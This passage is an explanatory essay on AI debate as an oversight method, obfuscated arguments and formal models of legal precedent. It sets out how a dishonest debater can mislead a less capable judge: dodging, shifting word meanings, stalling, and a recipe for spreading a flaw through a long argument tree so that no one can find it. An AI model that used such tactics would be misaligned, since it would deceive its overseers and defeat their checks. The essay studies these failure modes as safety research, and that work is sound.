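# Obfuscated arguments and long chains of legal interpretation

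## What are AI debate and interpretive argument?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Interpretive argument is the reasoning a lawyer uses to get from the words of a legal text to an interpretation of it. The two subjects have separate literatures, but both would apply if AI systems argued over what a constitution or charter means before an adjudicator who had to follow the argument.

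### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a gap in existing training methods. People can train a system by showing it what to do or, where they cannot do the task themselves, by grading its attempts. Grading stops working when an answer has flaws too subtle for the grader to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be wrong in ways the grader cannot see, so someone has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate continues this process until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. Irving later told Quanta Magazine that debate was a variant of Christiano's efforts to break complex questions into easier ones.

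AI debate is a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner by following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The judge may see very little of the underlying material. If the question concerns an enormous image or the whole internet, the debaters reveal small pieces of it as they go, and those pieces have to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never shown.

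In the original plan, the debates happen during training. Copies of one model debate each other repeatedly, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. In a legal use, by contrast, the advocates would presumably argue each case in front of the adjudicator who decides it.

### Why refuting a lie should be easier than telling one

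The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The intuition is that a false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, and a debater who defends it has to keep making up claims until one contradicts something the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game about a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Each debater may talk freely but may reveal only one pixel. The honest debater says the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater claims the picture shows a dog, so he cannot concede the eye and calls it a blade of grass. But grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so he needs another explanation. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest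 debater reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

The scoring also favours the honest side. In competitive debating, judges penalise a team that leaves an opposing argument unanswered. In AI debate, a debater can win by showing one flaw in any of the opponent's arguments, so the honest debater can choose which argument to attack, while the dishonest debater has to defend them all.

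The 2018 paper has one machine experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. The honest debater's share fell to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for its opponent. The dishonest debater did better when it could change its story, which seems relevant to advocacy. But the experiment is thin evidence about language, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and nobody had to follow an argument in words.

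Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as something to test in each setting, and they list ways it could fail. Human judges may side with what they already believe, or get lost in statements full of unfamiliar terms. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language summary, adds that training is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements. Even so, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues still make the same basic case for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They start from the idea that humans cannot efficiently judge what a system does, but a second superhuman system can point out the flaws.

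### Recursion: checking one small claim

A judge with ten minutes cannot check a long argument, so debate uses recursion to narrow what the judge must check. Suppose a debater supports a claim with several subclaims that together imply it. If the claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false too. The opponent picks one to dispute, and the debate moves to that subclaim alone. The debater then has to support it with smaller subclaims, the opponent picks again, and this continues until the judge can decide the disputed point directly.

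In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they turned this into explicit rules at OpenAI in late 2019, with people as debaters. They had first tried free-form debates about physics puzzles, and found that a dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them and steer attention away from the weak part of the case. Under the new rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, then objects to parts of the other's argument. The opponent may concede or challenge each objection. The next round is only about one of the challenged objections. The winner of the last round wins the debate, and the judge uses earlier rounds only for context. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

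In one example of a debate, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. The dishonest debater supports the count of nine partly by claiming that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, so the next round covers only this smaller range. The dishonest debater now needs two primes between 5 and 10, where the honest debater finds one. The judge can check 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, see that only 7 is prime, and so decide who was right about the primes up to 20 without counting them all.

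The word "between" is ambiguous, so before objecting, the honest debater asked whether it included the end points. The dishonest debater had to commit to an answer, which was above 5, up to and including 10. If the dishonest debater had included 5, its count of two would have been correct, but it would have counted 5 twice in reaching its total, and the honest debater could have objected to that instead.

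In theory, the same method scales very well. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a range far too large to count. The debater must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which. The debate continues on that half, so after about *n* rounds a single number remains. For a range of roughly a trillion (2⁴⁰), the debate takes about forty rounds, and the judge only has to do a little adding and subtracting and test whether one number is prime.

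Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a more general version. Let *H* be a judge that can answer yes-or-no questions in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The questions *q* that the judge can decide alone, as *H*(*q*), form the class P. If one system may offer a piece of evidence *x* for the judge to check, the judge can decide whether there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds, which gives the class NP, which includes P. If an opponent can then reply with *y*, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that the first debater wins only if there is an *x* for which *H* holds for every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Debates of polynomial length can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of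 memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues rightly call this an analogy, since it assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters who play perfectly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the theory of debate, explains that perfect play in the 2018 model means debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, but in a recursive debate the honest one still has to know which subclaim to pick.

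### Four kinds of interpretive argument

Lawyers also support large claims with smaller ones, though the smaller claims vary in kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Modes of Constitutional Interpretation* (2018), a guide for members of the US Congress, describes eight methods that the Supreme Court has used to interpret the Constitution. Three of these methods and argument from purpose are enough to build a long interpretive argument.

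An argument from text relies on the plain meaning of the words. For example, a 34-year-old cannot be president of the United States, because the Constitution requires a president to have reached "the Age of thirty five Years".

An argument from precedent relies on what courts have already decided. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Arizona's voters could let an independent commission draw electoral districts. The Constitution leaves the manner of holding congressional elections to each state's "Legislature", but the Court read that word broadly, relying on decisions from 1916, 1920 and 1932.

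A structural argument infers meaning from how a document arranges institutions and their relations to one another and to citizens. *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) gives *Crandall v. Nevada* as an example. No clause of the Constitution mentions a right to travel between states, but the Court struck down a state tax on people leaving or passing through Nevada because citizens might need to cross state lines to exercise their other rights.

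Purposive argument is inference from a provision's purpose. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court allowed evidence that police had gathered in good faith under an improperly issued warrant, reasoning that excluding such evidence would rarely serve the purposes of the rule against using unlawfully obtained evidence.

The Congressional Research Service classifies *Leon* as an example of pragmatism, because the Court also weighed the harm of failing to convict guilty defendants. The boundary between purpose and consequences is not sharp. Purpose has a more settled place in the interpretation of ordinary statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) names purposivism and textualism as the two main theories of how judges should read statutes.

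These arguments differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Anyone can verify the age requirement, and anyone with a library can verify that a 1916 decision contains a certain sentence. But judges have latitude in how broadly they read their earlier decisions, and structural inference gives them even more. In *Morrison v. Olson*, the Court upheld a law under which the Attorney General could remove an independent prosecutor only for good cause, finding that it did not interfere too much with the president's duties. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, also argued from the separation of powers, but concluded that the law took away a control that belongs to the president alone. It isn't obvious what would serve the same purpose as the number 7 in a debate between those two positions.

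### Opposed advocates before an adjudicator

One reason to have AI systems argue such questions against each other is that judges have begun to consult them singly. In an insurance dispute, the US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" in the ordinary sense of the word. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, report that the model gave an unqualified yes, and that other prompts produced the opposite answer. They call the general problem ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one of a word's several legitimate readings and the user never sees the others. They also mention the old puzzle of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park, where the text and the likely purpose of the ban support different answers. A single system may give either answer with a tidy explanation,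 but an opposing advocate would have a strong incentive to raise the reading that the first one left out.

Another reason to use debate is that checking a text can take expertise. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. If a language model drafted a law, very knowledgeable lawyers would need to check every line. An equally skilled opponent could do much of that reading and direct the human to the phrases that matter. The same reasoning applies to interpreting a text.

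The adjudicator could itself be an AI system. Some laboratories already train models to judge their own outputs against a written list of principles, often called a constitution. These principles are as open-textured as many legal ones, so an AI adjudicator applying them has an interpretive problem much like a court's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied one company's principles and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as a benefit to humanity.

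The designers of debate also had courts in mind. OpenAI's summary compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury, and Irving and colleagues write that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. But they point out where the comparison fails. Their debaters choose which answer to defend and may both defend the same one, whereas a lawyer argues for the client. A lawyer with a weak case is also not a dishonest debater in the relevant sense, unless the lawyer believes the reading is wrong. Another difficulty is that many arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong whole, so refuting one piece proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, and say that we can only find out whether this works by experiment.

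Debate also assumes that one answer is better than the other. Legal materials sometimes fail to settle which reading is correct, which is known as indeterminacy, and then there may be no lie to refute. Even when a correct reading exists, the honest advocate has to find the false step in the opposing case. Researchers have since described obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. A constitutional reading can depend on a long chain of precedents and inferences from structure and purpose. Can such chains also hide a mistake from both advocates? If so, would later debate protocols help an honest advocate before a human or AI judge?

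## How can an argument be known to be wrong when nobody can find the mistake?

In late 2019 Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a practice debate about water squirting out of two pipes. She was confident that, friction aside, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any sound argument that the distances differed would therefore have to involve friction, but she could write a respectable one that did not. Under Bernoulli's principle, which ignores friction, a liquid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. That suggested a higher pressure in one pipe, which should push the water further. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest debater was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the flaw.

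The perpetual motion argument let Barnes know that the conclusion was wrong without finding the mistake in the argument for it. This is common. An accountant whose books do not balance knows that there is a wrong entry before finding it. But in recursive debate, this kind of knowledge does little to help the honest debater, who has to choose a subclaim to dispute. The judge might find the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing, but would then be weighing two large arguments as wholes, which recursion is meant to avoid.

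### The physics debates

The pipes puzzle came up in the OpenAI experiments with human debaters. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful understanding of concepts but very little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that the debaters could reliably answer and that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They avoided a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain what the videos showed. They had problems with other questions when someone writing the dishonest case noticed that it was quite reasonable. So they wanted debates with one right answer and a debater who understood why it was right, conditions that a court can't count on.

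In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had added a rule for almost every trick a dishonest debater had found. They also now screened judges, accepting people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

One trick was to return to the same question repeatedly, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano responded by deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will earn the points back, while a dishonest debater who is only searching for one will not. Another trick was to make several true claims that were misleading together. The honest debater could not object to any of them individually, so each round now included a question about whether the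 claims supported the answer.

The debates also needed a rule for scoring probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks the better answer after learning the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule under which debaters do best, on average, by stating their real confidence. They also let an answer depend on earlier answers. An honest debater who knows that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which is false, could then give A a 50% chance and give B no chance if A is true.

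### Cross-examination

Barnes told the podcast host Filan in 2021 that she was most pleased with the cross-examination rule, which deals with words that change their meaning during a debate. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that does not make the water spill. An increase in the total displacement would, but the total does not increase. The dishonest debater could defend either half of the argument by switching to the meaning that made that half true.

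To prevent this, the rules call for saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer. The honest debater can attack the half of the argument that is false under the copy's answer or, if the copy's answers vary, show the judge the contradiction. A person can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the question.

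Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which covers problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. But the theory assumes that once the dishonest debater has committed to a definite argument, the honest debater can see which part of it is false. This is a fair assumption for the iceberg, because anyone who knows the physics can find the false half once the word has one meaning.

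The assumption fails for the two pipes. The honest debater can ask what "pressure" means and get the same clear answer every time. The dishonest debater cannot give the mistake away, because it does not know where the mistake is either. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated and wrote that they had no fix for the problem.

### Two claims about a very large number

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with about 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Business Standard's *Explained* says numbers like it protect websites and banks because computers can easily multiply two primes, but conventional computers have no known practical way to recover the primes from the product. Suppose the question for debate is whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself.

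The honest debater says that the number is composite, and can show this without naming a factor. Fermat's test is an old way to do this. If an odd number *N* is prime, then dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by *N* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation never uses its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run a test of this kind on a 617-digit number almost instantly. The honest debater runs one and offers a proof that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

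The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Together, these claims imply that the number has no factors. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of them is false, and has to choose which one to dispute.

The honest debater can get the first choice right. One prime lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other lies above it, so wherever X falls, one side of it must contain a prime. But the debate then moves into that range, the dishonest debater divides it again, and soon the honest debater can't tell which part contains a prime. If the debate has reached the range below the square root and each split halves it, about a thousand correct choices in a row would find the prime, so a debater who could make those choices reliably could factor RSA-2048.

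The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that the proof of the test contains a mistake it cannot locate. If the judge checks one step from each argument, the honest debater's step will be correct, and the dishonest debater's almost certainly will be too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the whole range into many intervals at once and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of those claims are false, and the honest debater has to check them all.

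Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would defeat debate. The proof of the test is fairly short, and the honest debater could persuade a judge that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The failure to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, even though the failure to find a factor is evidence of very little.

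Whether an argument is obfuscated also depends on what the people or systems debating it can find out. In early December 2026 there were rumours that an AI had broken RSA-2048, but 路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, found that no government, company or research team had announced it. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a smaller, 260-digit number from the same series, in September 2026, using about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time. If the example's two claims had been about RSA-260, they might have stumped a pair of debaters in August, but anyone can now refute them by looking up the factors.

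### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method, which doesn't require hard arithmetic, for defending an answer that may be false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be something an honest debater would say, and substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help prove the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each of these arguments in the same way.

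The 50% matters because it leaves the honest debater unable to tell which part of the argument to dispute. If the subclaim were plainly false, the honest debater would dispute it. If it were plainly true, the mistake would have to be in the step from the subclaim to the answer, so they would dispute that step. At 50%, the mistake is equally likely to be in either place.

Formal logic gives an exact example of this. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims both A and "if A, then F" (written A ⇒ F). An if-then statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, A ⇒ F is false. If A is false, A ⇒ F counts as true, and the false claim is A. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but nobody knows which because nobody knows whether A is true.

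The debater now takes two more statements, B and C, again with even chances. To support A, it claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, it claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are four possible cases, and each leaves one false claim:

| Is A true? | Is the other statement true? | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
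| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has a chance of about 0.1%. The debater who built the argument knows no more than the opponent about where the mistake is, because it uses only statements whose truth that debater does not know. Although the two debaters disagree completely about F, they nearly agree about each claim. The honest debater can only say that it is about 99.9% likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says that it is certain.

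Barnes and colleagues had already found a similar trick with counting. In the debate about primes below 2ⁿ, the honest debater wins by knowing which half of the range has the wrong count. Suppose instead that both debaters know the total for some large range but can only estimate the count for each half. The dishonest debater adds, say, 8 to the true total, then raises its estimates for the two halves equally until they add up to the false total. Each half is now wrong by about 4, which is too little for the honest debater to notice with the same rough method. The error halves again at each round. If repeated splitting produces a million small intervals, about eight of which have wrong counts, an honest debater who has to guess at every split has roughly a 1 in 130,000 chance of reaching one of those eight.

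A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* objects that it may often be hard to spread an error so evenly, because the structure is quite constrained and happens to be easy to produce with prime factors. In other subjects, a lie might contradict something checkable within a few steps. If researchers could identify when the method works, judges could limit their suspicion to those cases.

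### Honest arguments that look the same

Barnes and Christiano applied the recipe to their physics puzzles by writing out dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument was a tree in which every claim rested on smaller ones. At the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree held the mistake, and they saw no way to find it except by reading every claim.

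They then drew parts of the trees for honest arguments, which were also large. Two of these trees already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The arguments were largely conjunctive, meaning that an error in any one of many claims could make the whole argument fail. The debaters also disagreed very little about the smallest claims. The largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%.

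A judge can hardly be expected to settle a disagreement that small. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 99.9% likely to be true, the dishonest debater says 96%, and the judge scores them with the standard logarithmic rule. If the claim is true, the honest debater scores ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, more than the dishonest one. If it is false, the honest debater scores ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7, less. The judge should therefore favour the honest debater only if at least about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano found that their judges would often need to be at least 99% confident, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. The difference between 100% and 96% still matters, because thirty independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right have only a 29% chance of all being right. Small doubts may build up across legal issues in the same way.

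According to one reader's summary of the finding, an expert can generally argue for a false claim so that an equally good expert can't find the flaw and the argument doesn't immediately look suspect. Barnes agreed, adding that the argument only has to look all right to the judge. But she also said that her team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. She told Filan that they had written a number of arguments, looked them over and judged that the method seemed to work, which was not a robust experimental demonstration. The tactic's value was even less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion.

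Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. That is true of the two pipes, but Barnes and Christiano built the trees on purpose. Together, the examples show that able people can produce such arguments in mechanics, but not how often the arguments would beat a fresh expert.

### Six conditions

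From Barnes and Christiano's account, an obfuscated argument defeats the honest debater when all of the following hold:

1. Both debaters have an independent route to knowing that the conclusion is wrong.
2. The argument contains only a few flawed steps, and these are enough to make it fail.
3. The argument is too long for anyone to find a flaw by checking steps one after another or at random.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are.
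5. Honest arguments for true conclusions can be just as long and just as fragile, so the judge cannot reject an argument for its form.
6. The honest debater cannot show the judge that a flaw in an honest argument would have come to light.

The last condition needs explaining. In the RSA example, the honest debater can break the symmetry between the two sides by saying that the proof of the test is short, that any flaw in it would be easy to find, and that the opponent has found none. Elsewhere the honest debater may have no such reply. A flaw might really be hard to find, or the debater might not know whether it would be, or might know from experience but be unable to put the reason into steps a judge could check. Barnes's example is a physicist's feeling that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean. She could sense that an argument about mechanics looked fishy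 because an argument from energy would usually be simpler. Most judges lack that sense in most fields, just as Barnes lacks it in quantum physics, where she told Filan she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

Other descriptions of the problem are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a case in which exactly one subclaim is false and the opponent can do no better than guess at random which one it is. Buhl and colleagues require that finding the flaw be computationally intractable for both debaters. They treat obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the result that a complete examination of the argument would give. The broader list is more useful outside mathematics because people can rarely prove there that a search is intractable.

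### Why spot checks do not help much

Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake, and one who checks a hundred still has only a 50% chance.

The judge also learns almost nothing from ten clean checks. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. A sound argument always passes the ten checks, and a flawed one passes 95% of the time, so the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

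Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If 20 of 200 steps are bad, ten random checks find at least one of them about 66% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it takes many errors to overturn it. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

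This is much weaker than what was originally hoped for debate. If a judge can check nearly every step, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a checker read them. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in a class called MA, where one party writes out an entire proof of polynomial length and a judge, who may make random choices, checks it. The 2018 result had suggested that debate could handle all of PSPACE. Later protocols were designed to recover some of that lost power.

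It also leaves out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step and that supports the same confidence. The expert relies on concepts that took years to learn, and trusts them partly because they have worked before. When the opponent builds an argument out of unfamiliar pieces, the expert may be able to use those concepts to tell that the conclusion is wrong, but not to find the bad piece.

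### Stalling and long-windedness

A dishonest debater can also win by wasting time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this mathematically. Debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who has patience for only so many. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that makes the honest answer look wrong. The honest debater can correct this by revealing another fact, but doing so uses up a turn. In a harder version, each distraction takes several turns to correct. When the judge runs out of patience, they go with a first impression that may be wrong.

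The honest debater in this model can answer every distraction but does not have enough time, so a longer debate solves the problem. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each side gets *N* turns, their debates reach the truth on any question that depends on at most *N* facts. Extra turns help much less against an obfuscated argument, because the debater does not know what to say and can only guess again.

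Great length alone doesn't create the problem either. The prime-counting debate can cover an enormous range, and the honest debater still wins by knowing which half to dispute. The dishonest case about RSA-2048, by contrast, starts with two short, clear sentences.

For the same reason, a judge could not solve the problem by penalising long arguments. Kovařík and Carey describe "unfair questions", where the true answer depends on many facts all holding at once. The honest debater has to establish every one of them, while the opponent only has to avoid helping, so a penalty for length would disadvantage the honest debater.

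## How do precedent, structure and purpose combine into one long argument?

Many legal claims also depend on several things being true at once. A company that sues a rival over a trade secret has to show both that the information was a trade secret and that the rival misappropriated it. A court may settle each point by comparing the case with earlier ones, and those comparisons may depend on further points. Whether such an argument could contain a mistake that neither advocate could find depends partly on how its steps rely on each other. Researchers in AI and law, who build formal models of legal reasoning, have worked out these dependencies in most detail for precedent, usually with trade secrets as the example.

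### What one precedent settles

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, proposed what he called the result model of precedent. It describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, illustrate it with four factors:

- F1: The plaintiff disclosed the information while negotiating with the defendant.
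- F2: The defendant paid the plaintiff's former employee to switch jobs, apparently to get the information.
- F4: The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement.
- F6: The plaintiff took security measures.

F1 favours the defendant, and the others favour the plaintiff. An old case forces the outcome of a new one if the new case has every factor that favoured the old case's winner and no new factors against that side. In symbols, Pro(old) ⊆ Pro(new) and Con(new) ⊆ Con(old), where Pro and Con are the sets of factors for and against the side that won the old case, and ⊆ means "is contained in". "Forces" means that any other decision would be inconsistent with the old one, though real courts sometimes decide otherwise.

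Suppose a plaintiff won a case with F1, F2 and F4 but not F6, because the court thought the payment (F2) and the agreement (F4) together outweighed the disclosure (F1). Any later plaintiff with F2 and F4 must then win too, with or without F1 and F6, because the first plaintiff won despite F1, and F6 could only help. The four factors can occur in 16 combinations, and this decision settles four of them. It does not settle a case with F2 and F6 but not F4. Good security (F6) might make up for the missing agreement, but no court has compared the two.

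In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken proves that an advocate can check whether a precedent forces the outcome of a new case by listing the relevant differences between the two cases. If there are none, it does. In his trade secret example, one plaintiff won after the defendant had deceived her, and another lost after the defendant had only bribed an employee. In the new case the defendant also bribed an employee, but the plaintiff had taken security measures and a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. Both precedents have relevant differences from the new case, so neither forces the outcome and the court has to weigh the factors itself.

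Gaps like this are common. CATO, a well-known program for teaching trade-secret law, has 13 factors for each side. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) points out that this allows 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference. Horty's other model, the reason model, makes precedents cover more cases by using only the factors the court treated as sufficient. If the court in Prakken's example had held that the deception alone was enough, later plaintiffs would not also need security measures. But then the advocates have to agree on what the court's reason was.

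### Carrying a classification upward

Courts often decide intermediate questions between the facts and the outcome, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship. Van Woerkom and colleagues extend Horty's model to cover these intermediate concepts, and call the result hierarchical precedential constraint. Plain facts at the bottom of the hierarchy support or oppose legal concepts, which support or oppose more abstract concepts, up to the outcome at the top. The model compares a new case with precedents at every level. A concept that the new case needs can apply because the court has already found that it does, or because another precedent forces that finding.

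In one of their examples, a court has found that the parties had a confidential relationship and that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, but it has not decided whether the information was a trade secret. The plaintiff wants to rely on precedent A, where the plaintiff won because there was both a confidential relationship and a trade secret. To use A, the plaintiff must first establish that the information here was a trade secret too. Precedent B supplies that step, because the court in B held that efforts at secrecy made the information a trade secret even though people could get it elsewhere. B therefore requires the court to classify the information as a trade secret, and A then requires it to rule for the plaintiff. The argument works even if the plaintiff in B lost for some other reason.

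Once a court has classified the information as a trade secret, the next level up uses only the classification. In another example from van Woerkom and colleagues, the precedent concerned worthless information that its owner had guarded, and the new case concerns valuable information that its owner had not guarded. The defendant can point out the difference in effort, but the plaintiff can reply that both cases involve a trade secret. The model keeps no record of which precedents forced which concepts, though they say that explaining a decision would require one. An opponent would need that record too, because someone who checks only the comparison with A will find nothing wrong even if the plaintiff has misread B.

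Researchers disagree about whether intermediate concepts should have this much influence. Adding them can settle cases that the plain facts leave open, or reopen cases that the plain facts settle. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, concludes that they should help to explain outcomes but never constrain them. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, take the opposite view. One of Bench-Capon's objections is that different facts can establish the same concept with different strengths. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, reply that some of his examples treat a concept as a matter of degree, which calls for a different version of the model. In the yes-or-no version, at least, a barely established finding counts as much at the next level as an undisputed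 one.

### How a later fact or decision undoes a conclusion

Suppose a plaintiff once won with F2 as the only factor. In a new case, the court knows that the defendant paid the former employee (F2) but has not yet decided whether any other factor applies. For now, the precedent forces a win for the plaintiff. Then the court finds that this plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations, which the earlier plaintiff had not done. The precedent no longer forces that result, although nobody made a mistake in applying it.

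In the hierarchical model, a new precedent can also stop an old one from applying. Suppose a plaintiff relies on a case about a trade secret that nobody could have obtained legitimately. The court has not decided whether anyone could have obtained this plaintiff's information legitimately, so the precedent still applies. Another court then holds that information counts as legitimately obtainable if it is already known or available. This plaintiff's information was available, so there is now a factor against the plaintiff that the old case lacked, and the precedent no longer applies. In Horty's original model, a new decision can contradict an old one but cannot stop it from applying in this way.

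Debaters would have to agree on a fixed list of facts and decisions, because otherwise a subclaim could be true when one debater states it and false by the time the other disputes it.

### Where structure and purpose come in

Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, expected the reason model to apply when courts use precedents to interpret statutes or constitutions as well. But the model governs only the steps that rely on precedent, and an argument from structure or purpose may rest on considerations that no earlier court has weighed. Bench-Capon and Atkinson noted in 2021 that nobody had yet formalised precedential constraint for values, which are the aims that factors promote.

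Some decisions create a test instead of weighing factors. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court devised a three-part test for whether public money for religious schools violated the First Amendment. A decision like this determines which subclaims later arguments need, but a court still needs some other reason to choose that test.

An invented example shows how the different kinds of step fit together. A city bans "vehicles" from a park and fines a man for riding an electric scooter there. The city relies on three things:

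- An earlier court held that a moped is a vehicle.
- Another section of the ordinance allows bicycles on the paths and does not mention scooters.
- The purpose of the ban is to protect people on foot.

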